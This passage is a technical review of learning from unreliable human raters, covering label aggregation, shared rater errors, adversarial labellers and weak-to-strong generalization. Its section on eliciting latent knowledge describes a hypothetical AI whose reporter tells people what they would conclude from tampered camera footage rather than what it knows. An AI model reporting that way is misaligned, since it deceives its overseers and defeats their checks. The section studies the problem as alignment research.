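On the myth questions, raters are wrong 90% of the time, so the flip rate there is above one half. With unlimited labels, a learner flexible enough to fit any pattern would reach 80% accuracy, the same as a vote among very many raters. It could do better only if something other than the labels counted against the myth, such as knowledge from pretraining. Theories of how a student model can surpass a single weak teacher are attempts to explain when this happens.

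Some raters give wrong answers on purpose, and the damage they can do depends on whether they choose the items. If an adversary can set the labels on a random 40% of items, honest labels still outnumber false ones on every kind of item, and Diochnos shows that the learner needs no more data than it would if labels were flipped at random.

An adversary who can replace the items as well as the labels can do much more damage than one who can change only the labels. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ if the adversary controls a share $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the examples. For an error of 5%, that share is 4.8%. The adversary picks two rules that differ on a single question, which makes up 5% of the honest data. It then submits the wrong answer to that question as often as honest raters supply the right one, so the data contain both answers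 equally often, however much the learner collects. This is a worst case, but errors could be concentrated similarly wherever people choose what to rate.

### Estimating each rater's accuracy

A majority vote wastes information when some raters are much better than others. Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben and Cal are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority vote is right 79% of the time, less often than Ana alone.

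*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) gives the weights for the most accurate vote. If a rater has the same accuracy $p$ whether the true answer is yes or no, the rater's weight is proportional to $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Ana, who is right 90% of the time, gets 2.20, while Ben and Cal, who are each right 60% of the time, get 0.41 each. Ben and Cal together cannot outvote Ana, so the weighted vote always matches hers and is right 90% of the time.

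To set the weights, a developer has to know each rater's accuracy, which seems to require ground truth. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way round this for patient records whose true entries nobody knows. Their method, expectation-maximization (EM), estimates the answers and the accuracies together:

1. Guess the answer to every question, usually by majority vote.
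2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing their answers with the guesses.
3. Use these accuracies to calculate the probability of each possible answer to every question.
4. Estimate the accuracies again, giving each possible answer credit in proportion to its probability.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

The full method estimates a separate rate for each type of mistake, such as recording a severe symptom as mild. The table illustrates the loop with a simpler version that estimates one accuracy per rater. It gives the estimates for Ana, Ben and Cal, assuming unlimited questions and equal numbers of yes and no answers.

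| Estimate | Ana | Ben and Cal |
|---|---|---|
| First, from the majority vote | 82% | 76% |
| Second | 78% | 70% |
| Third | 77% | 67% |
| Sixth | 77% | 64% |
| Final | 90% | 60% |

The first estimate overstates Ben's and Cal's accuracy, because the majority vote counts them as right whenever they agree with each other. When they both disagree with Ana, the loop then gives their shared answer a probability of 69%, so Ana still gets partial credit. By the sixth estimate, her weight exceeds Ben's and Cal's combined. The estimates reach their true values after dozens more rounds, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of EM as "slow but sure".

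Without partial credit, step 3 would simply choose the likelier answer, so Ben and Cal would keep outvoting Ana and the loop would always return the majority vote. Even with partial credit, Parisi and colleagues warn that the loop often stops at estimates that are better than any close alternative but not the best overall. They recommend starting from something more accurate than a majority vote.

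Probabilities are also useful after the loop finishes. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) used a simulation to compare several ways of training a model on uncertain labels. Keeping only the most probable label for each item gave the least accurate results. Sampling a label according to its probability was better, and using the probabilities directly was better still.

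### Accuracy from agreement alone

EM can work without ground truth because accurate raters tend to agree with each other. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, calculate accuracy from agreement directly, with no loop. Score a rater +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one, so that a rater with accuracy $p_i$ has an average score of $a_i = 2p_i - 1$. Score each pair of raters +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, and call the average $c_{ij}$. If their errors are independent, then

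$$c_{ij} = a_i a_j$$

With three raters, there are three of these equations and three unknowns, so

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

Ana agrees with Ben and with Cal 58% of the time each, while Ben and Cal agree with each other 52% of the time. The three pair scores are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Ana's score is √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8, so she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives Ben and Cal scores of 0.2 each, so each is right 60% of the time.

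Parisi and colleagues use the same idea for larger groups. They calculate how strongly each pair of raters' answers vary together. They prove that if the raters err independently, these values follow a single pattern that can be used to rank the raters by accuracy.

The square root gives the size of a rater's score but not its sign. Three raters who were right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as Ana, Ben and Cal do. Researchers therefore assume that raters are better than chance. *Embroid* (2023) assumes this of every source of labels, and Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming it of most. Han and colleagues exclude raters who are worse than chance, whom they consider less realistic in ordinary crowdsourcing. The assumption seems fair for careless raters, who will rarely do worse than guessing. But most raters may do worse than guessing on questions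 about a popular myth, and the method would then choose the wrong sign.

### When raters share errors

Now suppose Ben and Cal both rely on the same dubious website. Each is still right 60% of the time, but they agree with each other 80% of the time instead of 52%. They each still agree with Ana 58% of the time. Ben and Cal's pair score is now 0.6, so the formula gives

$$a_{\text{Ana}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.6}} \approx 0.21, \qquad a_{\text{Ben}} = a_{\text{Cal}} = \sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$$

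The formula therefore estimates Ana's accuracy at about 60% and Ben's and Cal's at about 89%. A vote weighted by these estimates follows Ben and Cal whenever they agree and is right only 68% of the time. Asking more questions would not help, because Ben and Cal would still agree 80% of the time. Dawid and Skene's loop would converge to the same wrong estimates, since these fit the answers perfectly.

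Adding a fourth rater exposes the problem but does not solve it. Suppose Dev is right 60% of the time and his errors are independent of everyone else's. There are now six pair scores and only four accuracies, and no set of four accuracies fits all six scores if everyone's errors are independent. A developer could therefore tell that someone is sharing errors. But two explanations fit equally well:

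- Ana is 90% accurate and Dev 60%. Ben and Cal are 60% accurate and share errors.
- Ben and Cal are 89% accurate. Ana is 60% accurate, Dev is 53% accurate, and Ana and Dev share errors.

If yes and no are equally common and each person is equally accurate on both, any given combination of answers has the same probability under each of these explanations. More ratings from these four people therefore could not show which explanation is correct.

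A developer who knows which raters share sources can do better. Fu and colleagues' method lets the user specify which label sources depend on each other. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between language-model judges, which may share prompts or fail in the same ways.

Parisi and colleagues consider a "cartel" of raters who push their own answers. They show that a cartel adds a second pattern to the pair scores, and that their weighted vote resists a small cartel better than a majority vote does. Raters who share a false belief affect the data in much the same way without conspiring, and they may be far too numerous to count as a small cartel.

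### Questions of different difficulty

Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that a rater is equally likely to make a given mistake on every item with the same true answer. Han and colleagues tested this assumption on five dentists' ratings of about 4,000 X-rays for tooth decay. The fitted model predicted more X-rays with closely split votes than there were, so the assumption described these dentists poorly. Models in which some X-rays were harder than others matched the votes more closely.

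Han and colleagues also used ratings of about 3,000 sentence pairs by nearly 200 online workers. Allowing for difficulty improved predictions there too, but no model reproduced every feature of the ratings well.

These tests measure how well a model predicts dentists' ratings, not how well it finds decay. Estimating an X-ray's difficulty is useful when dentists disagree about it. But if nearly all of them miss the same cavity, their votes look like those on an easy X-ray of a healthy tooth.

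### Why some trusted ratings are needed

A few reliable answers would settle whether Ana is the expert. Suppose a developer finds the correct answers to ten questions on which Ana disagrees with both Ben and Cal. She will be right on about 84% of such questions if she is 90% accurate and the other two share errors, but on about 2% if Ben and Cal are the accurate ones.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, NeurIPS 2016) explains why a developer can't avoid this step when reliable raters may be a minority. Suppose 40 of 100 raters score a set of chatbot answers honestly. Another 40 copy the honest raters' pattern of scores but shuffle it, so that, for example, answer 212 gets the score for answer 7. The two groups are equally large and consistent, so someone who sees only the scores can't tell which is honest. The argument assumes adversaries who coordinate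 perfectly, so a real dishonest majority may well leave clues.

Steinhardt and colleagues also prove that a small number of trusted ratings is enough. Their method relies on reliable raters roughly agreeing on which items are best. If at least a quarter of raters are reliable, there can be at most four separate groups of that size, and the developer can compare each group's choices with a few ratings of their own. The number of trusted ratings needed doesn't grow with the number of items or raters, but it does grow with the precision required. Halving the error that the developer will tolerate takes about four times as many trusted ratings and, for the guarantee to hold, sixteen times as many ratings from each ordinary rater.

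The theorem assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and broadly agree with the developer about which items are better. The method therefore recovers the developer's judgement and extends it to items the developer never saw. If the developer believes a myth, the method will select the raters who believe it too.

### Predicting the truth or predicting the rater

A model trained on human labels might learn what is true or what a rater would say. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem when training image classifiers in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*. One part of their system estimates the true label, and another describes each rater's mistakes. Together, they predict the label each rater will give.

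Infinitely many combinations of the classifier and the model of rater error fit the same labels. In one, the classifier gives the true label and the error model accounts for all the raters' mistakes. In another, the classifier has learnt mistakes that the raters share, and the error model counts those mistakes as correct. Tanno and colleagues prefer the combination in which the raters are least accurate. They prove that this identifies the correct combination if a rater's mistakes don't depend on the particular image and if, averaged over raters, correct labels outnumber each type of mistake. Both conditions fail when nearly all raters mislabel a particular kind of image.

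*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses a harder version of the problem. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show and chooses actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows a picture of it. To predict that picture, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The developers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using simple cases in which people can be confident of the right answer.

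Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The "direct translator" answers using the system's information about the vault. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. If people labelled every training case correctly, both reporters would match every label, so the labels would give no reason to prefer either. The two differ only when the video is misleading, and in those cases the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

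Christiano and colleagues add that any human mistake in the labels favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake, but a simulator cannot predict a random slip from the item. If raters make only random errors, with flip rates below one half, the best prediction of a rater's label is the true label, and the simulator has no advantage. Errors that raters share are predictable. In the myth example, a model that always gives the true answer agrees with 70% of the labels, while one that gives the most common rater answer, including the myth, agrees with 86%. Training that rewards agreement with the labels will favour the second model.

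This argument concerns what could happen in the worst case, and it isn't evidence that any real model simulates its raters. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. They find it plausible that the most natural way for a model to answer is to translate what it already represents, but imitating human beliefs may be easy for a model trained on a great deal of human writing.

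Researchers have looked for training methods that would rule out the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a collection of proposals and counterexamples, describes one that rewards a reporter for answers that are more variable or harder to predict. The idea is that a simulator's answers should vary less because they are based only on what a person could see. The counterexample is a reporter that picks at random among the situations consistent with the video. Its answers are just as variable, but they give no information about whether the diamond is there.

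Developers could also include cases where they know the truth but expect raters to get it wrong. For example, they could tamper with the camera themselves and penalise any reporter that labels the diamond safe. The human simulator would then no longer fit the training data. However, a reporter could still learn to predict what the developers would say, given everything they know. It would pass every test the developers can mark but could still be wrong about tampering that none of them can detect.

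## Experiments with human labels and known answers

In theory, a model can outperform its raters when their errors are mostly random. Researchers have tested this using judgements from doctors, chess players and online workers, on tasks where the answers could be checked separately. The models usually seem to beat the typical rater, and methods that account for differences between raters usually beat a simple vote. There is much less evidence that a model can beat the best rater, and most of it comes from chess.

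### Doctors grading eye photographs

Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors grade the damage from photographs on a five-point scale. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) trained neural networks on such grades, which were unreliable. Two doctors grading the same image agreed 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded an image again repeated the original grade 70.7% of the time.

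In their first experiment, Guan and colleagues replaced some of the correct labels on 50,000 images of handwritten digits with random wrong ones and trained a small network on the result.

| Training labels that were wrong | Network's error on new images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

When 80% of labels are wrong, the right digit is still the most common label, at 20% compared with about 9% for each wrong digit. But Guan and colleagues calculated that 60,000 of these labels contain only about as much information as 1,148 correct ones. In practice, training on about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results.

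Doctors' errors are less regular than this. In the main experiment, 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded about 126,500 training images. For the test, three retina specialists graded 3,547 other images and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. The table compares four ways of using the training grades.

| What the network learnt from | Error on the test images |
|---|---|
| The average of the doctors' opinions on each image | 23.83% |
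| Labels from an algorithm that first estimated each doctor's accuracy | 23.74% |
| Each doctor's grades separately, with equal weight for each predicted opinion | 21.86% |
| Each doctor's grades separately, with more weight for some doctors | 20.58% |

The two more accurate networks had a separate output to predict the grades of each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images, and a 31st output for everyone else. During training, each network used an image to train only the outputs for the doctors who had graded it. On a new image, it combined all 31 predictions. This probably helps because only a few doctors graded each training image, so the average grade depends on which doctors they were. If a strict doctor calls an image moderate and a lenient one calls a similar image mild, the network can learn how each doctor grades instead of attributing the difference to the images.

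Guan and colleagues set the weights without ground truth. For each training image, they combined the predicted opinions of the doctors who had not graded it, and adjusted the weights until the combination matched the opinions of the doctors who had. A doctor therefore gets more weight for helping to predict colleagues' opinions. This works well against careless grading, but if most of the doctors share a mistake, those who make it would also get more weight.

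The experiment compares ways of using the doctors' grades, but it does not compare the network with those doctors, because they did not grade the test images. A rough calculation suggests that the network was more accurate than a typical doctor. If the doctors were equally accurate, erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the other four grades, their 55.4% agreement would mean each was right about 73% of the time. Shared errors would make the true figure lower. The best network was right 79% of the time, though perhaps on easier images.

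### Later tests on other tasks

In *crowd-hpo*, Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) compared 13 methods for learning from many imperfect raters, using five datasets with human labels and correct test answers. They made 35 versions of these datasets by keeping different subsets of the labels. Training on the majority vote consistently ranked worst, while methods that estimate each rater's reliability did better. The 35 versions are not independent tests, because they come from only five datasets, but the pattern held across music, images and text.

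Their data also show how little a vote can achieve with a few labels per item.

| Task | Labels per item | Wrong labels | Wrong after a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 4.2 | 44.0% | 30.3% |
| Scenes in photographs | 2.5 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Lookalike animals | 5.0 | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| News topics | 3.0 | 40.4% | 35.5% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 5.5 | 20.9% | 11.0% |

If workers had erred independently on the film reviews, a majority vote of five workers would have been wrong only about 6.5% of the time. Some sentences were presumably hard for everyone.

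Herde and colleagues caution that the ranking of the better methods depends on how researchers choose the training settings. On the news data, one method moved from ninth place to first after tuning. Tanno and colleagues' method did poorly with default settings but much better with tuned ones. Small differences between these methods in older papers therefore mean little. Guan and colleagues' result is less vulnerable to this problem because they also tuned the network they were trying to beat.

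### Chess players

Chess allows a comparison with the best rater, because every player has a rating based on results. For *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on games from the website Lichess. They used only games by players rated up to 1000 for one model, up to 1300 for another and up to 1500 for a third. Each model learnt to predict the next character in a written list of moves and was never given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

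Copying the players perfectly would not be enough to beat them. Suppose there are $k$ players, and player $i$ chooses move $y$ in position $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. A model that learns to predict a move by an unknown member of the group learns the average of these probabilities, $\bar{f}$. Its expected performance $R$ is then an average too:

$$R(\bar{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

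So a model that picks moves in proportion to the probabilities it has learnt cannot beat the best player. It can do so only if it favours the likelier moves. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, $\tau$, which changes the probability of each move to

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{\bar{f}(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} \bar{f}(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose the model gives the best move a probability of 40% and each of three blunders 20%. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 57% of the time, and near 0 almost always. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats every player at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would beat them all by always choosing its most probable move. That move would win a vote among the players, so low temperature acts as a majority vote.

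The theorem does not guarantee that the vote is right. Zhang and colleagues prove that voting helps in two simple cases. In one, a single player knows the best move but sometimes plays at random. In the other, each player plays perfectly in some positions and at random in the rest.

They then tested each model in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels of strength. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than the best player in their training data. Most of the benefit of low temperature came from large improvements in a few positions, which fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders.

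The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues think these players were too alike. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who often slips, and different players slip in different ways, so a majority vote recovers the stronger play. But 1500 players differ from 2000 players in more than how often they slip. If most of them lack the same understanding, they will choose the same inferior move, and that move will win the vote.

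To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions, using entropy, which is higher when choices are more evenly spread. Variety fell as the rating limit rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. This is consistent with their explanation but far from proving it, since they did not vary diversity while holding skill constant. The two successful models also stopped at about 1500, so models of this size may struggle to play better than that from lists of moves. The vote is also partly figurative, because most positions after about move 15 have occurred only once and the model must generalise from similar ones.

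The proof that copying is not enough assumes that every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position. Abreu and colleagues drop this assumption. For two experts, $a$ and $b$, they show that a model can beat both by plain copying only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_x$ is an expert's expected performance on question $x$ and $g$ is the share of the training data on $x$ that the expert supplies. In other words, people must tend to write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right 90% of the time on law and 50% on medicine, and a doctor the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of questions on each subject, both score 70%. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that copies the text scores 86%. Abreu and colleagues tested this only on their simulated experts, so it is unclear how often real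 writers meet the condition.

### Judging factual claims

*Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) uses questions closer to the kind a chatbot's raters face. In the study, 376 US citizens recruited online each judged the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. They had 20 seconds per claim to mark the probability that it was true, from 0% to 100%, which produced 451,200 ratings. The table shows how often different ways of combining about 100 ratings per claim gave the right answer.

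| Method | Accuracy | Uses known answers |
|---|---|---|
| One participant chosen at random | 62% | No |
| Majority vote | 70% | No |
| Average rating | 75% | No |
| Average after converting ratings to log odds | 77% | No |
| The same, after correcting each person's habits | 82% | Yes, for 600 other claims |
| Statistical model of each person | 83% | No |

The majority vote's low accuracy suggests that participants made the same errors. If each participant were independently right 62% of the time, a majority vote of 101 people would be right over 99% of the time. The actual vote was right about 70% of the time with ten ratings per claim, and barely improved with more. So on roughly three claims in ten, most participants judged the claim wrongly.

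The statistical model did much better without any known answers. It extends Dawid and Skene's loop to probability ratings. For each participant, it estimates how often they use each fifth of the probability scale when a claim is true and how often when it is false. If a participant puts 40% of true claims and 10% of false claims in the top fifth, their rating there multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four. If another participant puts 30% of each kind there, the same rating leaves the odds unchanged. If someone uses the top fifth more often for false claims than for true ones, their rating there lowers the odds. The algorithm multiplies these factors across participants, updates its estimates of which claims are true, and repeats.

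The algorithm therefore corrected many answers that most participants had got wrong. Correcting everyone's ratings in the same way gave no improvement, so the gain came from differences between people. An algorithm can correct even a majority error without ground truth if the people who reject it have proved more reliable on other claims. The better-informed participants may also have been wrong about the remaining 17% of claims.

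It is less clear whether the method beats the best individual. Stinson and colleagues used known answers to find the most accurate participant, then relied on that person's ratings of new claims. They plot the result beside the other methods but do not state its accuracy in the text. They clearly show only that their method beats the typical participant and several ways of pooling everyone's answers.

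The algorithm was also overconfident, because it treated the participants as independent when many presumably knew the same facts. Stinson and colleagues could correct its probabilities using about 100 claims with known answers. Unlike a trained language model, the algorithm cannot judge a claim that nobody has rated, because it only combines ratings.

### Estimating expertise while training a language model

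Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, build the estimate of reliability into the training of a language model that can then judge new items. Their method gives each annotator $i$ an expertise score $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess among $K$ options:

$$P(\text{label} = y \mid \text{question}, i) = \beta_i\, P_{\text{model}}(y \mid \text{question}) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

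Training adjusts the model and the annotators' scores together. If an annotator keeps giving labels to which the model assigns low probability, their score falls and their labels have less effect. The method requires a record of who gave each label, but it works even when each item has only one label.

Ghiasvand and colleagues used simulated annotators and real ones, who had labelled four collections of text. The table gives results for a model that could use every available label. The model has 250 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

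| Task | REALM | Ordinary training | Majority vote first | Dawid–Skene first | Training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 93.5% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| Toxic comments | 73.1% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 74.4% |
| Film-review sentiment | 89.3% | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 90.8% |
| Emotions | 61.5% | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 70.2% |

With only one label per comment, where voting is impossible, REALM still reached 92.4% on personal attacks, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training.

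A typical project would probably see smaller gains than these. On each task, Ghiasvand and colleagues kept only the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels. For personal attacks, they kept 300 of 4,048 people. REALM made almost no difference on the emotion task, where the labels came from trained raters of similar quality. The "correct" labels are reference labels for matters of judgement, such as whether a comment is toxic. The study doesn't show that the model beat the best annotators, some of whom agreed with the reference labels every time, though perhaps on few items.

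One simulation used two-choice questions about everyday physics and three invented annotators, one right 90% of the time and two right 10% of the time. After ordinary training, the largest model scored 26% on new questions, much worse than guessing. With REALM it scored 76%, close to the 78% it reached with correct labels.

The labels alone cannot explain this. About 63% of them were wrong, so a model that always gave the wrong answer would fit them better than one that was always right. The same is true under REALM's formula, which would then treat two of the three annotators as the reliable ones. The likely explanation is that the language model already knew some everyday physics from its earlier training, which made the accurate annotator's labels look more plausible from the start. REALM would then have given those labels more weight.

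### Why contested claims are harder

Most of these tasks suit the methods. Guan and colleagues deliberately made the errors in the digit labels random, and beginners at chess blunder in many different ways. Doctors' disagreements about retinal photographs do not follow party lines. Stinson and colleagues included claims about politics as general knowledge, not to test claims that divide political groups.

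Suppose 60 raters support one party and 40 support another, and each group tends to accept false claims that flatter its own side. If both groups are equally good at geography, their geography answers give an algorithm no basis for weighting one group's raters above the other's on claims about politicians. If the algorithm estimates reliability from the political claims instead, it may rate the larger group as more accurate only because more of its raters agree with each other.

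REALM has this weakness when it gives each annotator a single score for a whole task. Stinson and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reliable on some topics and not on others. They also warn that someone could earn a good record on ordinary claims and then use it to distort the results on the few they care about. A sincere partisan could have the same effect unintentionally.

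## Experiments with a weak model in the rater's place

Experiments with human raters are slow, and they need questions that people often get wrong but whose correct answers are known. In 2023 a team at OpenAI avoided both problems by replacing the rater with a small language model. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could check whether a larger model trained on the small model's labels became more accurate than the small model itself. They called this outcome weak-to-strong generalization.

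The team was mainly interested in the future problem of supervising models whose work people cannot check, such as a million lines of complicated code. The experiment is also relevant to today's raters, who supervise models that have read far more than they have.

### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. For each task, they followed three steps:

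1. Train a small model on correct labels, then use it to label new examples. This is the weak teacher.
2. Train a large model on the teacher's labels alone. This is the student.
3. Train a copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, meaning what the student could have achieved with ground truth.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

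PGR is 0.5 if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it is as good as if it had learnt from correct labels. PGR is negative if the student is worse than its teacher. Random errors in the test labels shrink the numerator and denominator by the same proportion, so they don't change PGR.

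| Task | Teacher and student | Ordinary training on weak labels | Most successful addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | GPT-2 level teaches GPT-4 | PGR typically about 0.5 | A "confidence loss", which raised PGR to nearly 0.8 |
| Chess puzzles | GPT-2 level teaches GPT-4 | Better than the teacher, but well below the ceiling | A chain of models of increasing size, each teaching the next |
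| Predicting preferences between chatbot answers | GPT-2 level teaches GPT-3.5 level | Particularly poor | Training the student on the task's text first, without labels |

OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, reports that the best language result was close to GPT-3.5's level. It adds that the student solved even hard problems that the small model had got wrong.

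The confidence loss lets the student's answers differ from its teacher's. It trains the student towards a weighted average of the teacher's probability and the student's own answer rounded to yes or no, whereas ordinary training uses the teacher's probability alone. Suppose the teacher gives a claim a 60% chance of being true and the student leans towards false. With equal weights, the target is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 0%, or 30%, which favours the student's answer. This helps if the student is usually right when the two disagree, but it can also entrench the student's mistakes.

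None of these additions worked on every task. The worst results were on predicting preferences, which is what the reward model does in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF on its own would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

### Why a student can improve on its teacher

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, in a simplified setting, the student improves on its teacher by at least the amount it fails to fit the teacher's labels, which it calls the misfit.

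Suppose two chatbot answers both deserve a score of 5. The student's pretraining has led it to represent the two answers as equivalent, so it has to give them the same score. If the teacher scores them 4 and 8, the student fits those scores best by giving both a 6. The teacher's average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and the student's is 1. The average squared distance between the teacher's scores and the student's is (4 + 4)/2 = 4, which equals the reduction in error.

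If the teacher instead gives both answers a 7, the student can copy these scores perfectly, so the misfit is zero and the student is no better than its teacher. In the first case, the student also kept the error that the two scores shared, an average overestimate of one point, and removed only the part that differed between them.

In general, let $f$ be the truth, $w$ the teacher's answers and $s$ the student's. Charikar and colleagues prove that

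$$\mathbb{E}[(s-f)^2] \le \mathbb{E}[(w-f)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(s-w)^2]$$

The proof starts by expanding the teacher's error:

$$\mathbb{E}[(w-f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(s-f)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(s-w)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-s)(s-w)]$$

The result follows if the last term is not negative. If it were negative, the student could get closer to the teacher's answers by moving its own slightly towards the truth. But training has already found the closest answers the student can give, so the term cannot be negative.

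This argument assumes that the student can produce the true answers, and that if it can produce two sets of answers, it can also produce any blend of them. The second condition holds when developers train only a model's final layer. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a student that can only approximate the true answers and sees a limited number of labels, which adds error terms to the bound. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification and to cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training language models.

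The theorem helps explain why a student trained to imitate its teacher might outperform it, but it assumes that the student can learn the truth. If pretraining has left the student better able to represent a popular myth than the correct answer, the guarantee does not apply.

### When the gain disappears

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which the student cannot represent the whole truth and is unable to copy one component of the supervisor's answers. If that component was wrong, dropping it makes the student more accurate than the supervisor and lowers its average squared error by 3, but if the component was right, dropping it raises the error by 1. The misfit and everything else a developer could measure without ground truth are the same in both cases.

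Adding supervisors does not solve this, because an error they all share cannot be detected from their disagreements. Li and Cai prove that a small set of correct labels can provide the missing information, and that the number needed depends on how many comparisons between supervisors remain unresolved, not on how complex the student is. Steinhardt and colleagues found something similar about trusted ratings.

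Li and Cai also show that a supervisor with large errors that the student cannot copy can be more useful than a more accurate one whose errors the student copies in full. Their results cover only linear learners, which are much simpler than language models, but they give a precise reason to examine what kinds of mistakes raters make as well as how many.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses how a small neural network, the student, could learn to recognise something its teacher cannot. Suppose the teacher, a simple model, can identify a dog by its face but not by its tail. It correctly labels photos that show both, and from these the student learns that the tail is also a sign of a dog. The student can then label photos that show only a tail, on which the teacher does no better than guessing. To learn this, the student needs enough photos that show both features. It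 might well fail if the teacher consistently called the tail-only photos cats, because many of the student's labels would then be wrong in the same way.

The student can also lose this advantage if training goes on too long. When data were plentiful, the student was nearly perfect early in training, while it still disagreed with some of the teacher's labels. When Oh and colleagues kept training until the student matched every label, its accuracy fell close to the teacher's. With less data, a student could match every label and still do well, as long as the dataset was not too small. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly warns against excessive training, and finds that the student's results depend heavily on the teacher's accuracy and on how well its confidence matches that accuracy.

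Too many weak labels can also be harmful. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a teacher and student of the same type and capacity. The student beats the teacher only when the number of labels is within a certain range. With too few labels it cannot learn the task, and with too many it reproduces the teacher's errors. When the student is larger than the teacher, more labels can help or hurt, depending on the student's size. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study of large language models that found a similar decline. A single teacher's errors don't average out as labels are added, whereas more data always helps when labels flip at random.

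### Choosing which weak labels to use

Newer methods try to discard the teacher's mistakes before the student learns them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether each of the teacher's labels is correct. Besides the label, the network uses the teacher's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it produces an answer, which can contain signs of a mistake that the answer doesn't show. They train this network on questions with known answers, use it to rate the teacher's labels on new questions without known answers, and train the student on the labels it rates most trustworthy.

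The table gives the accuracy of five students. Each was trained on the same number of examples whichever kind of label it received.

| Task and student | Teacher | Student before training | After random weak labels | After trusted weak labels | After correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
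| Competition maths, Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Trusted labels were nearly as good as correct ones on general knowledge and maths. On chess, one student did better with trusted labels than with correct ones, and the other did much worse.

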